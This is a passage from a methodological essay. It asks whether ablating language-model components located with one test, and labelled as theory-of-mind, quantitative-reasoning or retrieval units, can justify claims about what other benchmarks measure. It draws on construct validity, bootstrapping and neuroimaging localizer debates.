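The experiment measures only the left-hand side. A score of 0.04 on GSM8K fits $h=1$, $d=0.04$ and $c=0$, where the ablation eliminates quantitative reasoning but GSM8K barely depends on it. It also fits $h=0.04$, $d=1$ and $c=0$, where GSM8K depends entirely on quantitative reasoning but the ablation barely impairs it. It also fits $h=0$ and $c=0.04$, where the weights have nothing to do with quantitative reasoning.

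Comparing the two benchmarks narrows this down somewhat, because both results come from the same damaged model, so $h$ must be the same for both. If $c were zero for both, trivia would need quantitative reasoning six times as much as maths problems do. Almost nobody would accept that, so the weights presumably do something else that trivia needs. But this reasoning assumes we already know that maths problems need more quantitative reasoning than trivia, and Kim and colleagues designed their method to replace such judgements.

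The choice of which weights to rank also greatly affects the scores. When Kim and colleagues ranked all the weights, including attention, and removed the top 1.024%, accuracy fell to 0.0902 on GSM8K and 0.0163 on NQ-Open, giving scores of 0.88 and 0.91. They reasonably rejected this version because it made the model produce repetitive nonsense. Still, GSM8K's dependence on "quantitative reasoning" went from 4% to 88% without any change to GSM8K.

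Another study of the same Llama model provides evidence against the idea that GSM8K needs little quantitative reasoning. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) located attention heads using a dataset of arithmetic questions and set the top five to zero. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 37.2 points, while the average of four general benchmarks fell by 0.16 points. GSM8K therefore depends heavily on components that arithmetic also needs. Since Kim and colleagues left the attention heads intact, their ablation may have missed much of what the model uses to calculate.

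### What supports the names

Kim and colleagues support their labels mainly with a survey of human judges. Ten volunteers, all postgraduate students or early-career researchers, each read fifty questions, five for each of the ten abilities. They were given the definitions and chose which ability each question required. They chose the intended one 92.2% of the time, compared with 10% expected from guessing. Agreement was 98% or more for three abilities but only 74% for one, which Kim and colleagues don't name.

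The survey supports the claim that the questions look like tests of the intended ability. Kim and colleagues call this *face validity*, a term Bean and colleagues also use for whether a test appears, at first sight, to represent what it should. The volunteers saw nothing about the weights, so even a survey result of 100% would not show that the gradient picks out only weights for the intended ability. A reader will rightly call the question about Alice's apples quantitative, but the gradient also picks out weights that the model needs for reading the question and choosing an option, as it did with the false-belief stories.

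Even as a check on the questions, the survey is limited, because it doesn't test whether the marked answers are correct. In the sample that Kim and colleagues gave o4-mini for questions about relationships, Alice is Bob's mother and Bob is Charlie's teacher, and the question is who Alice is to Charlie. The options include "Not related", but the answer marked correct is "His grandmother". A volunteer who labelled this a question about relationships would be right, and the survey would count it as a success despite the wrong answer. One bad sample doesn't show that many of the 2,000 questions are faulty. But this ability has the highest score in the study, 0.3275 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, so the answers were worth checking.

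o4-mini also wrote all ten sets of questions, and every question has four options. Weights that help the model handle such options, or that respond to o4-mini's phrasing habits, could therefore rank highly for all ten abilities. Bair and colleagues found something similar in two smaller Llama models, where removing a single head lowered accuracy to about the level of guessing on both MMLU and a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, but left the average of three other benchmarks intact. They concluded that the head served multiple-choice knowledge questions rather than a particular subject. They found no such head in the 8B model that Kim and colleagues used, so the problem is possible there but has not been shown.

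The ten sets of weights may therefore overlap considerably. Kim and colleagues write of "distinct weight clusters" but don't report how many weights any two sets share. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes a five-step minimum standard for claims that a behaviour depends on a few neurons, which includes checking the overlap between located sets. That check would be especially useful here, because if the ten sets shared most of their weights, the nearly equal scores on MBPP would be expected and wouldn't show how many skills programming needs.

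The one example of a damaged model's answer is hard to interpret too. In a GSM8K problem, Charisma works eight hours a day and walks for five minutes of each hour, and the model must work out how many minutes she walks in five days. The intact model answered 200, and after an MLP ablation it answered 12,000. Every multiplication in that answer is correct, but the model counted five minutes of walking for every minute of the working day instead of every hour. One could call this a failure of quantitative reasoning, of temporal reasoning or of reading. Kim and colleagues don't say which ability's weights they had removed.

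### The comparisons that are missing

Neither the paper nor its appendices report a control with randomly chosen weights, so any damage of this size might cause a three-point drop on GSM8K. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes such a control for attention heads. It compares removing heads with assigned roles with removing random heads that have none. In Qwen3, removing the heads with roles did clearly more harm. In a Mistral model, accuracy fell sharply either way, so the drop there provides little evidence about the roles.

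The ten ablations can partly stand in for a control, since each removes the same number of weights. On GSM8K, the average score across all ten is 0.068, and the score for quantitative reasoning is 0.060. Removing the weights located for quantitative reasoning therefore did slightly less damage to a maths benchmark than removing a typical set located for another ability.

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) addressed the same difficulty in *Math Neurosurgery*. They ranked weights by their importance for maths problems, and found that removing the top-ranked ones destroyed performance on maths and on everything else. They then ranked the weights again on reading comprehension or general knowledge questions and excluded any that were important there too. Removing the remaining maths weights still destroyed maths performance, but harmed other tasks only about as much as removing random weights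 did. One of their five models was the Llama model that Kim and colleagues used. Christ and colleagues reported results for whichever share of weights worked best, between 0.01% and 15%, so these are best-case results. But excluding shared weights had a large effect, and Kim and colleagues excluded none.

The paper also doesn't test whether each ablation harms its *own* ability most. Kim and colleagues had 2,000 questions for every ability. They could have set some aside before ranking the weights, then tested all ten ablated models on the held-out questions for all ten abilities. If removing the quantitative weights lowered scores by 30 points on new quantitative questions and 3 points on the others, the label would have some support. If it lowered all the scores by 5 points, "quantitative reasoning weights" would mean little more than "weights that matter for four-option questions". In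 the rough model above, this test would estimate $h$, and the random control would give some idea of $c$.

The test is needed because the importance score doesn't show whether removing a weight would help or harm, so ablating the top-ranked weights may not damage the ability they are named after. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, recommends an evaluation protocol that includes a comparison with random components of matched size and a measurement of effects on other behaviours.

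Kim and colleagues tried removing shares of the weights from 0.001% to 4.096% and chose 1.024% as the smallest that produced a "clear, ability-specific signal" without unnecessary damage elsewhere. They don't say which test they used to judge the signal or how clear it had to be, and they don't report results for the other shares. If they used the ten benchmarks, they chose the share because it made the benchmarks' profiles look distinct, and then reported how distinct the profiles were.

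### What the method gets right

Benchmark Profiling avoids some of the faults that make this kind of argument worthless. It locates weights using questions separate from the benchmarks, so the quantitative weights weren't chosen for their effect on GSM8K. The results also contradicted several benchmarks' labels, which shows that the method doesn't automatically confirm them. Profiling a 7B or 8B model for all ten abilities takes only a few hours on high-end graphics processors.

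Some of the findings don't depend on the weights' labels. Kim and colleagues found that removing the inductive-reasoning weights lowered performance on CommonsenseQA more than any other ablation did (0.064), but lowered performance on NQ-Open the least (0.019). If the difference replicates, the two benchmarks depend on different parts of the model, although people group both under "knowledge" questions. But CommonsenseQA is multiple-choice and NQ-Open requires a written answer, so the format may explain the difference as well as any ability could.

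*Benchmark Profiling* seems to have attracted no published replication or criticism so far, but other researchers have studied its question without removing weights. Kearns looks for convergent and discriminant evidence in the correlations between benchmark scores. The Allen Institute for AI's *BenchMIRT* (2026) audits benchmarks one prompt at a time, because prompts in the same benchmark can require different abilities. For example, one question in a test of social stereotypes describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber. It probes for age bias, but the model also has to keep track of who is who. An Ability Impact Score averages over these differences within a benchmark.

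*Benchmark Profiling* tests its role labels less strictly than it tests the benchmarks. When the quantitative weights mattered little for GSM8K, Kim and colleagues revised their view of GSM8K. When removing the long-term knowledge weights slightly raised scores on LogiQA, they concluded that knowledge is a distraction on that benchmark. Either result could instead have been evidence against the label on the weights, which is the inherited-label fault on a larger scale. No result on the ten benchmarks could have forced them to give up a label, because they could always attribute the result to the benchmark.

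## When a test may help to justify another test

When a benchmark and a role label conflict, researchers can blame either one. Psychologists faced the same choice much earlier, because they had no trusted measure of anxiety or intelligence to check a new test against. They used tests and theories to support each other, provided that the two together made predictions that could fail. This approach is also the best defence of using one test to justify another.

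### Tests and theories that support each other

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, held that we say what anxiety is by stating the laws in which it occurs, a system they called a *nomological network*. Some of these laws connect anxiety to other psychological attributes, and others to things people can observe. If a psychologist claims that a test measures proneness to anxiety, the network might predict that high scorers' palms sweat more when they hear they have failed an exam, that their friends rate them as tense, and that patients with an anxiety diagnosis score above other people. Someone who thinks the test measures academic ambition would instead expect the scores to correlate with career aims. Each result is evidence for or against the psychologist's claim, even though sweating and friends' ratings are poor measures of anxiety.

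A test can later be used to correct the standard that first justified it. Psychologists at first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgments, and they would have discarded it otherwise. By 1955 they trusted the scale more than the teachers. If a child scored 135 and three teachers complained about how stupid the child was, Cronbach and Meehl would look for whatever had distorted the teachers' judgment or held back the child's schoolwork. They call this reversal the "bootstraps" effect and consider it legitimate. By the same reasoning, false-belief stories could justify a role label, the label could help to justify a new benchmark, and results on that benchmark could later show that the stories are a poor test.

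Cronbach and Meehl also mention a human precedent for ablation. Porteus, who had devised a maze test, found that patients did worse on it after brain surgery but not on conventional verbal tests. He argued that his maze was therefore the better measure of planfulness. This is close to the argument from A to B, with surgery in place of ablation, but it is stronger in two ways. Surgeons presumably didn't use maze scores to decide where to cut, and the verbal tests showed that the patients had not simply become worse at everything. Porteus still had to assume that the surgery impaired planning. Evidence for that would have to come from outside the maze test, such as how the patients managed their daily lives.

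If two tests that should correlate do not, either test may be flawed, or the theory of the construct may be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl let researchers revise whichever of these they trust least, but then require new data to test the revision. By that rule, Kim and colleagues' revised view of GSM8K was a new hypothesis to test.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) asks designers of language-model benchmarks to state which narrow tasks make up a capacity, and how it relates to other capacities, before they write any questions. For reasoning, Freiesleben starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human intelligence, which Kim and colleagues also used. Designers then build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and use a weighted average of the results as the reasoning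 score. Next they check whether reasoning scores across many models correlate positively with working memory and not at all with emotional intelligence, as expected. If the pattern is missing, they revise the benchmarks or the network of assumed relations, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

None of these steps involves looking inside a model. Freiesleben considers internal evidence only as a possible defence of Borsboom and colleagues' view that a capacity must exist before a test can measure it. Someone might point to located components as proof that the capacity exists. Freiesleben finds this unconvincing for now, because most of the mechanisms researchers have located concern narrow matters, like addition or the Golden Gate Bridge.

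Ablation could still fill a gap in this procedure, because it avoids the influence of model size that Kearns found in correlations between benchmarks. But a drop on B is evidence about theory of mind only if something in the network connects theory of mind to component C. *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?* raises the same difficulty for brain imaging: cognitive theories often don't predict where in the brain a process happens, so facts about location can't decide between them. Similarly, no psychological account of false belief predicts which weights of Llama 3 should matter, so any role label that researchers attach to the network is a further hypothesis.

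### Using one part of a theory to test another

Scientists often need one part of a theory to interpret the evidence for another part. In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour called this *bootstrapping* and held that it can be sound, as long as different data, interpreted the same way, could have produced an unfavourable result.

According to a review of *Theory and Evidence*, Glymour found this strategy in Newton's argument for universal gravitation, which drew on data about the Moon and falling bodies. A simplified version shows how it works. The hypothesis is that the Earth's gravity weakens with the square of distance. Nobody could measure the pull on the Moon directly, but Newton's laws of motion give the Moon's acceleration from the radius $r$ and period $p$ of its orbit:

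$$a = \frac{4\pi^2 r}{p^2} \approx 0.0027\ \text{m/s}^2$$

The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a falling apple is, so the inverse-square hypothesis predicts that it accelerates towards the Earth at $9.8/60^2 \approx 0.0027$ m/s². This agrees with the acceleration calculated from its 27.3-day orbit using the laws of motion. The laws of motion and the law of gravity belong to the same theory, but using one to test the other did not guarantee a match. If the Moon had taken 20 days to complete the same orbit, the laws of motion would have given 0.0051 m/s² and the hypothesis would have failed.

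Glymour at first allowed a hypothesis to help confirm itself. *Bootstrap Confirmation Made Quantitative* reports that critics persuaded him to drop this, and that he later required a test's assumptions to differ from the hypothesis being tested. By this standard, a result supports the claim that B needs theory of mind only if it could have gone against the claim and the role label used to interpret it does not already assume the claim.

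| How the team got C and its label | Could the result have gone against B? | Is the label independent of the claim about B? |
|---|---|---|
| Found C with B itself | No | No |
| Cites a group that found C with B and named it accordingly | No | No |
| Found C with A, which it trusts because the stories seem to need theory of mind | Yes | Doubtful |
| Found C with A, then tested the label on unrelated tasks | Yes | Yes |

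Only the last version clearly meets both conditions. The version before it meets them if the team has separate reasons to trust A, but not if the team trusts A only because it believes that tests of this kind, including B, measure theory of mind.

Papers on model internals often leave such assumptions unstated. Lin and Liu describe "validation metric substitution", in which researchers report a measurable success, such as an ablation effect, as though it also established the assumptions needed to interpret it. In their audit of ten papers, they judged that five did this outright and three in part. The two that avoided it were critiques of existing methods. In their audit of thirty papers, the count was 19 if they settled disagreements between coders strictly and 26 if leniently. Those coders did not read the main texts, where any caveats would be.

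Lin and Liu also point out that when B's score doesn't fall, concluding that B doesn't require the capacity assumes that the model doesn't spread it over many components. If it does, ablating some of them may have no effect. They ask authors to list each assumption and either test it or say what finding would count against it. For the label on C, an author might write, "If ablating C harms the copying of text as much as it harms false-belief stories, C is not a theory-of-mind component." Wu and colleagues' ablated models did get worse at repeating a passage, so their label might have failed this test.

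### How thermometers improved without a standard

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang asks how anyone could have known that a thermometer was accurate before accurate thermometers existed. Checking that mercury expands evenly as it warms seems to require a thermometer that is already accurate. People began with their own sense of hot and cold, and early instruments had to roughly match it. Later, people could use the instruments to correct that sense. For example, lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in iced water, but a thermometer gives one reading. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*, in which each stage of knowledge builds on an imperfect earlier stage and can correct it.

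One of Chang's main cases is the nineteenth-century physicist Victor Regnault, who tested types of thermometer by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers still agreed when he varied their construction, so he preferred them. The disagreement among mercury thermometers was reason enough to distrust them, and Regnault could detect it without a prior standard. The agreement among air thermometers didn't prove that they showed the true temperature.

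Researchers could do the same with role labels. They could locate C several times, using false-belief stories by different writers with different objects and phrasing, and check whether they find the same component each time. If they didn't, they would have reason to distrust the label without first knowing what theory of mind looks like inside a model. Tsvilodub and colleagues' four suites of items are a looser version of this check, and they didn't all pick out units in the same layers. The localizers might be unreliable, or theory of mind might have several parts.

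Iteration also requires that findings about C can lead researchers to change A. Suppose ablating C lowers accuracy on most false-belief stories but has no effect on a tenth of them. The researchers might examine those stories, discover that the model can answer them using a shortcut, rewrite them and locate C again. In *Benchmark Profiling*, by contrast, no result led Kim and colleagues to revisit the questions they had used to locate the weights.

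### The dispute over localizers in brain imaging

By 2006, researchers commonly used localizers to study areas such as the *fusiform face area*, a patch of cortex that responds more strongly to faces than to objects. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) defended the method in *Divide and conquer*. Because the position of such an area differs from person to person, they recommend finding it in each person with a short scan and then testing hypotheses about it on separate data. Using separate data avoids double dipping, and locating the areas first lets researchers test a handful of them instead of tens of thousands of voxels.

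The best example from Saxe and colleagues is the work of Epstein and Kanwisher, who found an area that responded much more to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. The response might have been due to the many objects in the rooms or to the rooms' spatial layout. In a second experiment, they showed people furnished rooms, the same rooms empty, and the same objects rearranged at random. Empty rooms produced about as strong a response as furnished ones, so layout alone seemed enough to explain it. In another case, later tests counted against a simple label. Jiang and colleagues located frontal and parietal regions that turned out to respond in a wide range of tasks, and argued against treating them as units with one function. Saxe and colleagues conclude that a region's name is a useful tool but does not establish what the region does.

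Friston and colleagues had objected, in *A critique of functional localisers*, that separate localizing scans can be unnecessary and sometimes give a biased picture of how the brain is organised. Friston and Henson (2006) put it more sharply in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, writing that the method can only address "the functional selectivity of functionally selective voxels", an "inherent tautology". They also objected that someone who examines a single area can't tell whether the same response occurs elsewhere. Many people came to think of the fusiform face area as *the* place where the brain processes faces, although the standard contrast picks out other regions too. They suspect that equipment played a part, since many early studies used a detector over the back of the head that was less sensitive to regions further forward. They prefer to combine the localizing contrast and the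 question of interest in one experiment and search the whole brain.

The charge of tautology is fair if researchers only repeat the contrast they used to find the area. It doesn't apply to the experiment with empty rooms, which tested something the localizer had left open and could have had either result. Ablating C and testing on B is also more than a repetition, unless B is another set of stories like those in A.

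The objection about other areas is easier to answer for a language model than for a brain, because researchers can record every unit and ablate any of them. But Friston and Henson's worry about context still applies fully. They note that a face localizer may engage different functions and regions if people perform a different task during the scan. Likewise, a component that matters when a model completes a sentence in a story may do something else when the model chooses among four options.

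Brains also share an anatomy, which helps researchers decide whether they have found the same area in two people. Saxe and colleagues identify the face area by its response and by its location on a specific fold of the cortex. Separately trained models have no comparable landmarks within a layer. "Theory-of-mind weights" in two models may therefore have little in common except the procedure that found them, so it is more important to check the label in each model.

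Localizers in neuroscience also had support from patients with brain damage and from many other tasks. Saxe and colleagues cite a lesion study in which damage to part of the visual cortex impaired the ability to recognize objects but not the ability to reach out and grasp them. They also describe an area that responds to bodies, where laboratories in Wales and the United States found the same subtle preference using different pictures and scanners. Ablation is far more precise than a stroke, but the site of a stroke doesn't depend on a localizer, and its effects can appear in anything the patient tries to do. In an ablation study, A determines where the damage goes and the researchers choose which benchmarks to check. A label that rests on one set of stories has far less support than the best-known brain areas have.

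### Whether a shared component is convergent evidence

A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that this support has to start somewhere, and that two tests provide convergent evidence if they look quite different but depend on the same component. However, tests can also converge because they share a flaw.

Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, describes a case from Matz and colleagues. ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their ratings correlated with one another at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the daters had exchanged contact details. If the raters had agreed only because each of them picked up something about the real outcome, the expected correlation between them would be the product of their separate correlations with it:

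$$0.12 \times 0.12 \approx 0.014$$

The actual agreement was at least fifteen times as high, so nearly all of it came from something else. Pita attributes it to a mistake the raters shared. They took negation as a sign of rejection, but in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction.

The same thing can happen with a component. Pita also discusses work by McCoy and colleagues, who trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models relied on how many words the sentences shared, and they scored below 10% on items where that gave the wrong answer, although random guessing would give 50%. Suppose a team used an ordinary test of this kind to locate the component that compares words, then ablated it and ran a second ordinary test. Both scores would fall, and the team could announce that two benchmarks had confirmed an "inference component", even though the tests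 had converged on word overlap.

Cronbach and Meehl therefore gave more weight to successful predictions about very different behaviours than to predictions about similar ones. They imagined a psychologist who finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities all correlate, and concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Then a test with wooden blocks, whose instructions the examiner mimes, also correlates with them, which casts doubt on the verbal interpretation. A fifth verbal test would have seemed to strengthen that interpretation. In theory of mind, a model could use the same shortcut on a benchmark about hints and one about false beliefs if both consist of short stories with the same telltale phrases, even though the two may seem very different.

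### When the argument adds support

How far a drop on B should raise confidence depends on how credible the label is. Let $q$ be the probability that C carries theory of mind and nothing else that B needs, and let $b$ be the probability, before the experiment, that B needs theory of mind. If the label is right, the drop shows that B does need it. If the label is wrong, assume that the drop leaves $b$ where it was. Then, roughly,

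$$P(\text{B needs T} \mid \text{B falls}) \approx q + (1-q)\,b$$

With $b = 0.4$, a well-supported label with $q = 0.9$ raises the probability to 0.94, while a doubtful one with $q = 0.1$ raises it only to 0.46. The formula also assumes that the evidence for $q$ is separate from the evidence for $b$.

So the argument can support the claim that B needs theory of mind under these conditions:

1. A has support of its own, which does not come from B or from tests with the same likely shortcuts.
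2. Researchers have tested the label on C with something other than A, and would have given it up if the result had gone the other way.
3. They located C without using B's items or close copies of them.
4. The shortcuts that might work on A don't work on B, so that ablating a component that serves only those shortcuts would leave B's score alone.
5. The team has said which results would count against B and which would count against the label.

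Kim and colleagues' study meets the third condition but not the second, and Wu and colleagues' social interpretation of their MMLU results fails the fifth.

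## Held-out behaviours: does the component matter where it was not sought?

The most direct way to test a role label independently is to use a *held-out behaviour*, one that researchers did not use to find the component but think needs the same capacity. If certain weights are responsible for theory of mind, disabling them should make the model worse at tasks other than the stories about keys and drawers used to find them, such as recognising that someone who remarks "lovely weather" in a downpour is being ironic.

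### How far the new test is from the old one

Researchers call a test "held-out" whether it uses new questions from the same template or measures something quite different. A test further from the original can expose faults that a closer one would miss.

| Held-out test, weakest first | Example for theory of mind | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| New items from the same benchmark | More stories about moved objects, from the same template | Researchers picked the component by luck |
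| New wording or format | The same stories told as dialogue, or with a free answer instead of two options | The component serves certain phrases or a way of answering |
| Another benchmark of the same kind | False-belief stories by other writers | The component serves the quirks of one dataset |
| A different behaviour said to need the capacity | Understanding irony | The component serves something else that false-belief stories need |

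If a component matters for irony, showing that it also matters for new stories about keys adds little evidence. The closer tests are still worth running because they help explain a failure on irony. If ablation harms performance on new stories from the old template but not on another writer's false-belief stories, the problem probably lies in the template, and there is no need yet to question the nature of theory of mind.

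The tests in the table only check for drops in performance, so an ablation that wrecks the whole model would pass all of them. Researchers therefore also need to test behaviours that should survive the ablation, and these should share a format with the behaviours that should suffer. If every harmed task is multiple choice, a model that can still write a poem may have lost only the ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

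### Retrieval heads and copying

An early and unusually thorough example comes from outside theory of mind. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that copy information out of a long document. (This is a different group from the Wu and colleagues who searched for ToM-sensitive weights.) To locate these heads, they hid one sentence, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text, the "haystack", and then asked the model about it. One needle was that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

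Each head's score was the average share of the needle it copied over about 600 trials per model (three needles, twenty text lengths and ten positions in the text). Heads that scored above 0.1 counted as retrieval heads, and only 3% to 6% did.

They then tested the heads in settings increasingly different from the one used to find them. On a new set of needles, disabling the top 50 heads brought every model's score below 50 out of 100, while disabling random heads lowered scores much less. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the task was still the same.

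A more realistic task used questions that GPT-4 wrote about recent news articles, so the tested model couldn't already know the answers. Disabling retrieval heads reduced F1, a measure of how well the words of an answer match the correct one, by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two reported results. Disabling randomly chosen other heads made no significant difference.

They also gave one model exam questions, maths problems and questions that require combining several facts, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Disabling retrieval heads hurt performance significantly when the model reasoned in steps and hardly at all when it answered at once. This is better evidence than another drop in score would be, because the questions were the same and only the need to look back at the text changed. However, a long answer gives any damage more chances to cause a mistake, and a small model probably solves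 few maths problems without working, so its score there has little room to fall.

These results support the label "copies from the text" well. The paper's title claims more, and Wu, Wang and colleagues write that the heads explain whether an output is factual or hallucinated. They mostly use "factual" to mean faithful to the document, which is narrower than true. Disabling the heads hardly affected the model's answers to exam questions from memory, although those answers can also be factual or not. A head that copies would also reproduce a false statement just as faithfully if the needle contained one.

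### Other tests, other heads

If these are *the* heads that retrieve information, a different test of retrieval should find the same ones. Several later studies make it possible to check this. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses 70 realistic examples to rank heads by how strongly they attend from a question to the passages that answer it. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) describes "contextual heads", which control how a model distributes its attention overall. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) describes "OCR heads", which read text in images.

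The studies measure overlap in different ways. One common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. If two sets of equal size share a fraction $f$ of their members,

$$J = \frac{f}{2-f}$$

so sets that share half their members score only 0.33. In the table, every set is compared with heads found by copying.

| Heads | Model | Shared | Jaccard |
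|---|---|---|---|
| Question-to-passage, top 32 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 of 32 | 0.14 |
| Question-to-passage, top 64 | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 of 64 | 0.33 |
| Contextual, top 20 | Llama 3.2 3B | 5 of 20 | 0.14 |
| OCR | Qwen2-VL 7B | About half, if the sets are equal in size | 0.35 |

The OCR study's figure is the highest of the four in the table, although the study calls it relatively low and the two kinds of head clearly distinct. All four figures are well above chance. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 32 would share one head on average. The methods therefore find related but far from identical sets of heads.

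Zhang and colleagues also took the top 32 heads they had found with realistic questions, disabled them in Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the needle test, which was held out for these heads. The model failed almost completely. Disabling the top 32 copying heads, which were found with the needle test itself, did much less damage. The copying score records where a head attends, but the answer can depend on heads that never attend in quite that way.

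Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, object to using any fixed set of heads. They recorded which heads were copying as the model wrote each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads were active at an average step, and 238 were active at least once. Jaccard similarity between the active heads and the fixed top 20 averaged 0.35, and across five models it ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. When they widened the fixed set to 100 heads, the similarity for Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0.12. They concluded that even a broad fixed set omits most of the active heads.

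The arithmetic suggests the opposite. If 13 heads are active and all of them belong to a fixed set of 100, then

$$J = \frac{13}{100} = 0.13$$

A similarity of 0.12 is therefore close to the highest possible, and nearly all the active heads must have been in the top 100. The active heads change from token to token, but mostly within the set that the original method finds.

Lin, Li and colleagues also disabled the active heads at each step, which damaged performance on the needle test far more than disabling the same number of heads from the fixed set. But they chose the active heads by picking the ones that copied the token the model was about to write, so they selected and tested the heads on the same items.

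Held-out evidence can also come from improving a model instead of damaging it. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, located retrieval heads with needle tests, collected a model's answers to ordinary chat prompts with and without those heads, and trained the model to prefer the answers it gave with the heads intact. They then tested it on long-document tasks with 128,000-token inputs. Llama 3.1 8B's score for citing sources rose from 3.09 to 5.25, and its score for ranking passages by relevance rose from 13.73 to 18.16. In a control where the rejected answers came from a model missing other, randomly chosen heads, the citation score rose only to 3.45 and the ranking score fell to 11.38.

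Without that control, the summarisation gain would have looked like evidence for retrieval heads. The score rose from 27.81 to 33.45, but the control version reached 34.62. In Qwen3 8B, disabling random heads gave a slightly better overall result at this length than disabling retrieval heads, 45.86 against 45.62. Ma and Okazaki attribute this to retrieval being less concentrated in Qwen3.

A study that locates components separately for each task has not run a held-out test, even if it covers many tasks. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), for example, ranks heads task by task and shows that these heads affect what the model writes next. This shows that each task depends on some heads. To learn whether the tasks depend on the same heads, researchers have to compare the sets or test one task's set on another task.

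*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) compared attention heads across seven datasets in which a model learns from labelled examples in its prompt. Heads that recognise which labels are available overlapped more between datasets than heads that work out which label fits an input, so only the first group can be given a general name with much justification.

In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) compared models trained on real and artificial versions of the same long-document tasks. The two kinds of training data produced largely the same retrieval heads, and models with more of the right heads did better. But some models had the right heads and still did worse than those trained on real data, so overlap between sets of heads doesn't show how well the heads work.

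All these comparisons concern transfer between behaviours within one model, whereas Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, considers transfer between models. Trott points out that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so "the same head" in two models has to be defined another way, such as by its function or the stage of training at which it appears. In small models trained from different random starting points, heads that attend to the previous token emerged at about the same stage, but their positions were less consistent. Even if one model needs C to perform well on a benchmark, another may not need any comparable component.

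### From belief stories to irony

For theory of mind, the study by Tsvilodub and colleagues comes closest to providing the evidence needed to support a role label. They had GPT-5 write the 1,400 items in their four localizer suites, then used the suites separately and in combination to locate units in 20 models in eight ways. They ablated each set of units and measured the effect on theory of mind, pragmatics and basic language ability. The two tests of basic language ability covered grammar and whether one sentence follows from another.

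They made six predictions. The table gives their estimates, pooled over all models and localizers. The estimates are on the scale of their statistical model, where a larger number means a larger effect.

| Prediction | Estimate (95% interval) | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation lowers theory-of-mind scores | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | Yes |
| It lowers them more than a control ablation does | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | Yes |
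| Ablation lowers pragmatics scores | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | Yes |
| It lowers them more than a control ablation does | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | Yes |
| Ablation does not lower basic language scores | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | Yes |
| It lowers pragmatics more than basic language | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) | No |

The estimates are weaker than "five out of six" suggests. The control ablation disabled units that barely responded to the localizers. Yet if the estimates are comparable, it damaged theory of mind by about 0.19 ($0.25 - 0.06$) and pragmatics by 0.23, roughly three-quarters of the damage from disabling the units that were supposed to matter.

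The prediction about basic language was supported only in that the interval includes zero. The interval also includes 0.30, the estimated damage to pragmatics, and it was bound to be wide with just two basic tests. The prediction that directly compared basic language with pragmatics failed. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe the evidence on this point as mild, which seems fair. Pragmatics may well have suffered more, but the experiment can't rule out that the ablation harmed language in general.

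Results for the separate localizers are more puzzling. Only ablating the units located by the suites about false beliefs and economic games clearly did more harm than the control on both theory of mind and pragmatics. Pragmatics is a different behaviour from those two suites' subjects. The suite about communicative intentions is the closest of the four to pragmatics, because it asks whether a remark is literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless. Yet ablating the units it located did not do clearly more harm than the control, and Tsvilodub and colleagues have no explanation. If all four suites located one theory-of-mind network, one would expect ablating the units from the closest suite to do at least as much harm as ablating those from the others.

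In a further analysis of some of the models, ablation harmed entity tracking about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. Entity tracking means keeping account of what is where as a text describes changes. Ablation had less consistent effects on a test of analogies. A model needs to track entities to follow the story about James's keys, and often to understand a remark in a conversation, so the units may serve entity tracking. Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may share this mechanism, which strengthens their caveat about whether the datasets capture the right concepts. The held-out test showed that the units matter beyond belief stories, but deciding whether they serve theory of mind or entity tracking requires a task built to separate the two.

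### Hallucination neurons

A language model "hallucinates" when it produces a plausible but false answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will. They collected true and false answers to questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two using the neurons' activity. A penalty on the classifier pushed most neurons' weights to zero, and they called the neurons with positive weights "H-neurons".

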